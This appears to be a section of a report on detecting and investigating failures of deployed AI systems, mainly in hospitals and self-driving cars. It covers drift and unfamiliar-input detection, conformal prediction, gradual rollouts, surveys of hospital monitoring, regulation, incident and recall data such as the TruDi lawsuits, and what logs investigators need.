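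Hospitals can also watch for earlier signs of failure, such as a sudden fall in the number of alerts or a blood test that stops appearing in the data. This indirect monitoring is good at exposing broken software, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that it can miss changes that matter to patients, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise for either direct or indirect monitoring.

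### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model will usually return a confident score even for a case unlike anything in its training data. A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks each case and is meant to flag these before anyone acts on the score.

One common check measures how far a case lies from the training data, allowing for how the inputs normally vary together. For example, a pulse of 50 and a temperature of 40 degrees are each fairly ordinary on a ward, but unusual together. The designer might set a limit that 1% of ordinary cases exceed, and send any case above it to a person.

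As with sepsis alerts, most alarms will be false if unfamiliar cases are rare. If one patient in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those patients and 1% of the rest, then among 100,000 patients it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999.

Detectors can also fail completely. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how likely an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than photographs like those they were trained on. Later detectors avoid that mistake, but none can catch an error that looks normal, such as an oximeter reading of 93% for a patient whose true value is 87%.

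It's harder to say what counts as unfamiliar for a language model, which has trained on text about almost everything. Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, their measure of disagreement separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for a simpler measure that ignored meaning. The method is useful but far from reliable, and the models tested are now old. It also can't detect an error that a model repeats every time.

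### Conformal prediction

A system can return several possible answers when it is unsure, instead of flagging strange cases. Conformal prediction determines how many, so that the set contains the correct answer at a rate the designer picks, such as 90%.

Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible diagnosis. The designer takes 99 past cases that the model did not train on and, for each one, records one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A higher number means a worse prediction. The designer then takes the 90th smallest number, because 90 is 90% of 100, the number of cases plus one. If that number is 0.85, the system will list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 12% for a blood clot in the lung, the system will list pneumonia and heart failure.

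If new patients come from the same population as the 99, the set will contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce sets too large to be useful.

The guarantee covers the average patient, not each group. Coverage could be 92% for four-fifths of patients and 82% for the rest:

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 82% = 90%

Among 1,000 patients, the sets would miss the true diagnosis for 64 of the 800 in the larger group and 36 of the 200 in the smaller one. A designer can choose a separate cutoff for each group, but only if the groups have been identified. This raises the smaller group's coverage to 90%, usually by giving its patients larger sets.

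Conformal prediction loses its guarantee under drift, when a hospital most needs a warning, because new patients no longer resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. The hospital can update the cutoff with recent cases, but only if it has their true diagnoses, which may come late or never.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts the method to text by splitting each answer into separate claims and deleting the ones the software is least sure of. The cutoff ensures that a chosen share of the shortened answers contain no unsupported claims. The method achieved shares of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. But *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) points out that reliability can vary with the topic and that such filters can delete many true claims. In a medical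 summary, deleting a drug allergy could be more dangerous than leaving in an invented detail.

### Releasing a new version gradually

Suppliers can limit the harm from a bad update by giving it to a small share of users first, but only if somebody notices the errors. Say a supplier's AI scribe writes 10,000 notes a day, and a new version gets a dose dangerously wrong in one note out of 1,000. If every user gets the update at once, there will be about ten such notes a day. If the new version writes only 1% of the notes, there will be about one every ten days, and the trial would have to run for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of producing at least one. With 10% of the notes, it would take about three days.

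Running the old and new versions at the same time gives a fairer comparison than measuring before and after a switch, because something like a flu outbreak affects both groups. It's usually better to switch whole wards than single requests, so that doctors don't get a mixture of the two versions, but a few wards give much weaker evidence than thousands of independent notes.

Some operators start in shadow mode. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes software that ran twelve models this way in Stanford's record system. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* reports a similar 77-day trial of a cancer model. The model could stay in use only if its AUC stayed within 0.10 of the original value, both overall and in each patient group. That limit is loose, and even a tighter AUC limit would not have revealed the VA's problem.

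After release, an operator can keep sending the live system a fixed set of questions with known answers, though this works poorly for rare faults like the ones in Claude. IHI, a US health care improvement organisation, suggests that hospitals also have clinicians regularly review the output of generative tools and collect comments from users, since standard metrics are poorly suited to these tools. User reports can catch problems nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of how common a problem is because people report only the errors they notice.

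Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking how long an organisation takes to detect a failure and recover from it, and what share of wrong outputs staff correct before anyone acts on them. A hospital could measure that share by adding known errors to practice cases, which it could also use to train reviewers.

When a check fails, the quickest remedy is often to roll back to the previous version. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises laboratories to set one threshold for a warning and another for stopping, and to have a rollback plan for each update. It treats retraining as an option once someone has found the cause, not an automatic response. Rollback works well for a faulty update but doesn't help with drift, because the older version is usually even more out of date. It also doesn't correct the notes that a faulty scribe has already written.

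Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the results. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans. Each plan specifies what to measure, when to review the measurements, who must act if they change, and how. The plans cover whether the software is running properly, whether it is still accurate and whether it still benefits patients and staff. The researchers acknowledge that this approach could cost too much for hospitals with limited resources.

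### How many hospitals monitor their systems

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures, drawn from a US survey. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. Of these, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored it after launch, and 58% said they had done so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know.

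These numbers probably make the hospitals look better than they are. Only about half of the hospitals responded, usually through their head of IT, and a hospital could answer yes even if it had checked only once, a month after launch.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) gives a worse picture, reporting that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after launch in 2024 and that most of those had no continuous drift detection. The 58.1% appears to be the survey's figure for hospitals that monitored "all or most" of their models, which leaves out those that monitored only some. The claim about drift detection may well be true, but the survey brief has no data on it.

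The use of generative AI has since grown much faster than the evidence about monitoring. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. An earlier study put the share at 32% in 2024, but counted only generative AI built into the record system. The 2026 paper also reports that 73% of hospitals used AI scribes and similar tools, but gives no figure for how many hospitals monitor them.

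Testing before launch is apparently common. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes a survey in which 92% of health systems said they evaluate outside AI tools before using them, but only 44% had a dedicated place to do it. The survey covered just over two dozen leaders, and UPMC has its own testing platform to promote.

Developers often don't plan for monitoring either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. It argues that monitoring should use formal statistical tests with known error rates, which a CUSUM monitor can provide.

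*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers watch for drift while hospitals check whether the tool is safe in their own workflow. But even a willing developer may lack the data to watch for drift, because patients' outcomes are in the hospitals' records, and privacy rules and incompatible systems can keep developers from seeing them.

### What regulators ask for

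Regulators want monitoring but leave most of the method to companies and hospitals. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models*, neither the FDA nor the European authorities specify how to detect drift. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use.

The FDA lets a manufacturer get changes to a model approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan covering what it may change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can retrain the model within those limits without a new application. Advance approval makes it easier to respond to drift, but the tests in the plan need to account for feedback from treatment, or an approved retraining could make the model worse.

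Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require developers to monitor those systems throughout their life. Operators will have to watch how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a fault somebody notices quickly, but it could be too short to detect drift like the VA's, which became clear only when researchers compared several years of records.

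Kolla and colleagues want regulators to go further, with regular audits and standards for how much drift is acceptable. A single limit would be hard to set. Over the same four years, the VA model's sensitivity barely changed while its PPV fell by about a fifth, so it could pass or fail depending on the measure. The lower PPV mainly wastes money in a program that offers extra nurse visits, but the same fall could be a good reason to stop using a model that sends patients to surgery.

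## Learning from incident reports and investigations

Some failures get past every test and monitor, and people learn of them only after somebody gets hurt. A nurse, a manufacturer or a lawyer may then file an incident report, which describes the event and names the system involved. A single good report can show that a kind of failure is possible, as the one about the Waymo taxi and the school bus in Atlanta did. But reports leave out all the occasions when nothing went wrong, so even a large pile of them doesn't give a failure rate. The number of reports depends on three things:

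reports = uses × share of uses with an event × share of events that someone reports

If the number goes up, any of the three may have risen.

### TruDi before and after machine learning

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would now use machine learning. According to a February 2026 Reuters investigation, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the announcement, and has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. The later reports describe at least ten injuries between late 2021 and November 2025, including a leak of the fluid around the brain, a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

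Going from 8 reports to 100 is a 12.5-fold increase. Suppose surgeons had used TruDi in 4,000 operations before the change. The comparison then depends on how many they have done since:

| Operations since the change | Reports per 1,000 operations, before | Reports per 1,000 operations, since |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 |

The reports are consistent with any of these rows because we don't know the real number of operations. The share of events that people report may also have changed, since news of a lawsuit can prompt a hospital to report an event it otherwise wouldn't have. If use tripled and the share reported doubled, the true event rate only about doubled (12.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.1). The injury figures are even less certain, because a count of one is consistent with a true average anywhere from almost zero to 5.6.

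Even a real increase wouldn't prove that machine learning caused it. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. But Acclarent has described the machine learning as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points the doctor picks. Faulty tracking hardware, or a scan that doesn't line up with the patient's head, could produce a wrong position even if the trained model worked correctly.

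Two of the patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023. Both are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed. Tangermann reports in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* that Fernihough's suit also claims Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for "only 80 percent accuracy" in some of it. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures, because placing an instrument within a millimetre 80% of the time is very different from naming the wrong artery 20% of the time. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the two cases can't separate the device's effects from the circumstances of one practice.

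Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Integra is right about the reports, but the lack of evidence doesn't rule out a link, and the companies are better placed than anyone else to look for one.

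These data would go a long way towards settling the matter:

- the number of operations each month with each software version
- for every reported event, the version and whether the surgeon was using the machine learning features
- the position TruDi displayed, next to an independent measurement of where the instrument really was
- the same figures from hospitals that were still running the old version in the same months

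Engineers could also test both versions on a model skull, where they know the instrument's exact position. If the new version were less accurate, that would be strong evidence, and nobody would have to wait for more injuries.

### What the recall figures support

A recall is firmer evidence than a report, because the manufacturer has usually accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records as of November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance. That is about double the paper's figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require prospective testing on people.

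The doubling means that a larger share of the recalls came early, not that manufacturers recall AI devices twice as often. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year.

The comparison is also weak because the figure for all devices comes from a separate study covering 2008 to 2017. Many of the AI devices were much newer, and a device cleared in late 2023 could only have had an early recall by November 2024. Suppose every 100 devices have one recall a year, however old they are. The first year will account for 20% of the recalls if researchers follow the devices for five years, but 50% if they follow them for two. Shorter follow-up could therefore explain some or all of the doubling. A fair test would pair each AI device with a similar device without AI from the same year.

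It's unclear how many of the recalls involved the AI. Manufacturers attributed 109 of them to diagnostic or measurement errors, which a bad model could cause, but 27 to physical or biochemical hazards, which a model usually couldn't cause. The study counted a problem more than once if it affected several devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

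A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), counted devices instead of recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices it covered, typically after 458 days. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, so hardware probably accounts for a good part of the recalls.

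Both studies link recalls to missing clinical evidence. In the earlier one, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In the later one, devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall risk at any given time, but this link is much less certain (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52).

Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database for adverse event reports and looked for manufacturers' safety notices in 18 European countries. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by name and may have missed some reports or notices, but a hospital that took an empty search result as a sign of safety would have misjudged about half of these devices.

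### Who has to report what

The main reporting routes differ in whom they oblige and what they make public:

| Route | Who reports | What | How soon | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals must, doctors and patients may | Deaths and serious injuries, and from manufacturers also dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturers 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospitals 10 working days | A searchable database |
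| NHTSA's crash order | Companies that NHTSA names | Crashes with automation in use in the last 30 seconds | 5 days if serious, otherwise monthly | Monthly data files, partly redacted |
| ECRI | Health care staff and organisations may | Suspected AI errors, including ones caught in time | No deadline | Annual lists of hazards |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone may | Harms and near harms | No deadline | Every entry |
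| OECD monitor | Nobody has to; it draws on news articles | Incidents and hazards in the news | No deadline | Every entry |
| EU AI Act (not yet in force for this duty) | Developers of high-risk systems must | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread | No duty to publish |

The FDA lets manufacturers combine some malfunctions of eligible devices into one summary report, so a single report can represent many events. Of the 903 devices in the later recall study, 552 were eligible. FDA reporting also covers only medical devices, which usually excludes AI scribes that only draft notes.

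NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the strictest reporting rules for cars. A company must report an alleged crash even if it hasn't verified the facts, and NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day if it doesn't. Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), that deadline forced companies to keep staff available every weekend, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. The five-day deadline that replaced it therefore seems reasonable, provided the company preserves the car's data in the meantime.

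But the order covers only crashes. None of the Waymo cars in Austin hit anyone when they passed school buses, so those violations didn't trigger a report. The order also depends on companies reporting crashes fully. Cruise's early reports on its 2023 crash in San Francisco left out that the car had dragged the woman, and the company later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that its crash counts are not adjusted for the number of vehicles a company runs or the miles they drive, because companies don't have to submit those figures. The counts can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Driverless cars usually send detailed data to their operator, but a manufacturer of ordinary cars with driver assistance may never hear about a crash unless the owner calls.

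ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has collected reports of faulty medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it began accepting reports of AI errors as well (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The service is free and confidential, and ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the sender. Staff who find a mistake in an AI scribe's note can report it to ECRI, but reporting is voluntary.

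Staff may also not know that there is anything to report. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong AI output in the past year, even though most respondents were in charge of quality, safety or compliance. Another 31% believed they had seen one, and 34% had not. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey is too small to give a national rate.

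The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty was due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Medical device makers will mostly keep reporting under existing EU device rules.

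### News stories and compulsory evidence

Public incident databases are easy to search, but they mostly contain incidents that journalists have covered. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed five entries. Four were about people misusing a tool, such as two police officers who tracked women with licence-plate readers. The fifth was about an AI system that failed on its own, a medical scribe that recorded an Australian patient as using psychedelic mushrooms. A news story from October 2022 about one of the officers had apparently just been added, so a chart of new entries per month would partly reflect when volunteers had time to add them. Failures that go unnoticed are unlikely to appear, because a patient who never learns that an alert failed can't tell a reporter about it.

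The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor in which AI writes the summaries. Its entry *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* classifies the Ontario audit as an incident on the grounds that the audit confirmed harm, or at least indirect harm. "Hazard" would have been the safer label, since the auditor counted errors in simulated visits. The page carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official view, but a researcher who downloads thousands of entries is unlikely to check each one.

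Incident databases are useful for finding kinds of failure that a designer hadn't thought of. Establishing the causes requires someone with the power to demand evidence. NHTSA can order any person to answer specific questions, and the NTSB's Waymo inquiry found the exact question the car sent and the one-word answer it got, which a newspaper could not have worked out from a video of the car.

However, compulsory evidence doesn't always become public. A court order keeps the surgeon's records in the Ralph case confidential, and the Pentagon has held back its report on the Minab strike. Investigators also choose a few serious cases, so their findings explain how a failure happened but don't show how common such failures are.

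### What a log has to hold

An investigator can demand only records that exist. Take the earlier example of discharge instructions that tell a patient to take 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg. To find out why, the investigator needs most of the following:

| Record | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|
| Input, such as the audio or blood tests | Whether it was true to the patient |
| Retrieved documents and their dates | Whether the current guideline reached the model |
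| Full prompt, including hidden instructions | Whether the software cut or added anything |
| Model and software version, settings and server | Whether a trusted copy gives the same answer |
| Output exactly as it appeared on screen | Whether other software changed the answer |
| Human action, with times | Whether the doctor opened, edited or overrode the draft |

If the prompt contained an old guideline, or the dose shown on the screen differed from the dose in the model's answer, the deployment pipeline caused the error. If the prompt was correct, the investigator can rerun it many times on a trusted copy of the same model version.

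Suppose the copy writes 50 mg once in 1,000 runs. The provider also had a server fault that week, which affected 0.8% of requests and produced "50" in 60% of those. A request then had a 0.48% chance of getting the wrong dose because of the fault (0.008 × 0.6) and about a 0.1% chance of getting it from the model's normal random variation. There is therefore about an 83% chance that the fault was the cause. If the log also recorded which server handled the request, the investigator could be almost certain which cause it was.

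If the copy often writes 50 mg, the model itself is at fault, but one case can't show that it is biased. To test for bias, the investigator has to compare error rates between patient groups across many logged cases, including ordinary ones in which nobody complained. The logs therefore need to include each patient's age, sex and other relevant details, or a secure way to look them up.

If the input, pipeline and model all worked as specified, the remaining possible cause is a gap between what the designers intended and what they specified. To confirm this, investigators need the written requirements, the training objective and the designers' reasons for their choices, as well as the system's logs. Waymo's recall report, for example, didn't include the requirements.

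The record of what people did matters because a click on "approve" looks the same whether the reviewer checked carefully or not at all. Timestamps help because a reviewer can't check a two-page note in three seconds. In a case like the false gun alert in Baltimore County, the log would also have to show who received each message.

Logs are much less useful if the provider has deleted the model version they refer to. A hospital can require its provider by contract to keep old versions for as long as the hospital keeps the logs. Similarly, after a serious incident, the AI Act requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

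### Privacy and liability

A complete log of a medical visit contains everything the patient said, and a thief or a curious employee could read it. Patients might tell their doctors less if they knew that a company kept the recording for years. These risks are a good reason to limit logs, but not to eliminate them. An operator can encrypt logs, store names separately and delete most recordings after a few months. It can also replace each retrieved document in the log with a short digital fingerprint that identifies the exact version, as long as the library keeps the document. Some investigations will still fail because they need recordings that have been deleted.

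NHTSA redacts the day of each crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number from its public files. This protects the people involved but makes it harder to match a crash with a police report or news story.

Liability can discourage people from keeping records or reporting errors. A detailed log may be the best evidence against the company that kept it, and a doctor who reports accepting a wrong dose recommendation may be admitting negligence. Fear already seems to stop people from reporting some errors. Failure to recognise and report harm is fifth on ECRI's list of the top patient safety concerns for 2026, and its chief medical officer warns that early signs of danger go unnoticed when staff don't feel safe speaking up.

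US law deals with this partly by separating learning from blame. It shields many reports to certified patient safety organisations from use in lawsuits, and it keeps the NTSB's official accident reports out of suits for damages. Injured people can still obtain the underlying facts, such as those in their medical records. Protecting software logs in the same way would go too far, because a patient like Ralph might then be unable to find out what the software displayed during her operation.

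Companies also object that reports can reveal trade secrets. NHTSA lets them ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. An outsider would need these items most to tell a faulty release from bad luck. The objection is partly justified for the description, which may mention how the software works, but it's weak for the version, because a company could give each release an arbitrary code. Outsiders could then count crashes by release without learning anything about the design, although they would still need the miles driven with each release to calculate a crash rate.
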